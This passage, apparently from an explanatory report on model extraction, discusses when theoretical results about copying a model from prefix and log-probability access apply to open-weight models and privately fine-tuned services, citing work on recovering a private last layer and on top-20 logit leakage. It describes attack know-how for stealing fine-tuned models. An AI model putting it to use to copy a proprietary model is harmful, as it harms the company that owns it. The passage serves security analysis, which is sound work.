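Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has all the access the theorems assume. They can fix any prefix, set the temperature to 1, read all the logits and keep the weights unchanged. They also already have the weights, so they do not need to steal them. Golowich and colleagues' experiments with OLMo and TinyStories relied on this kind of access.

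The theorems are more relevant when a company privately fine-tunes an open-weight model and sells access to it. If the company uses standard server software and doesn't restrict prefixes or log-probabilities, its customers have something close to the oracle the theorems assume. They also know the original model's weights, which may make copying easier. Carlini and colleagues mention earlier work that extracted a private last layer from a model whose other layers were public.

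Nie and colleagues calculated how much such knowledge helps when the service returns only the top 20 logits. If fine-tuning raised no hidden token's logit by more than 1, the average uncertainty would fall from 0.908 to 0.492. Their own mathematics model did not meet this assumption, because intensive fine-tuning had changed some logits by more than 4. A copier can't check the assumption from the top 20 logits alone, because it concerns the hidden tokens.
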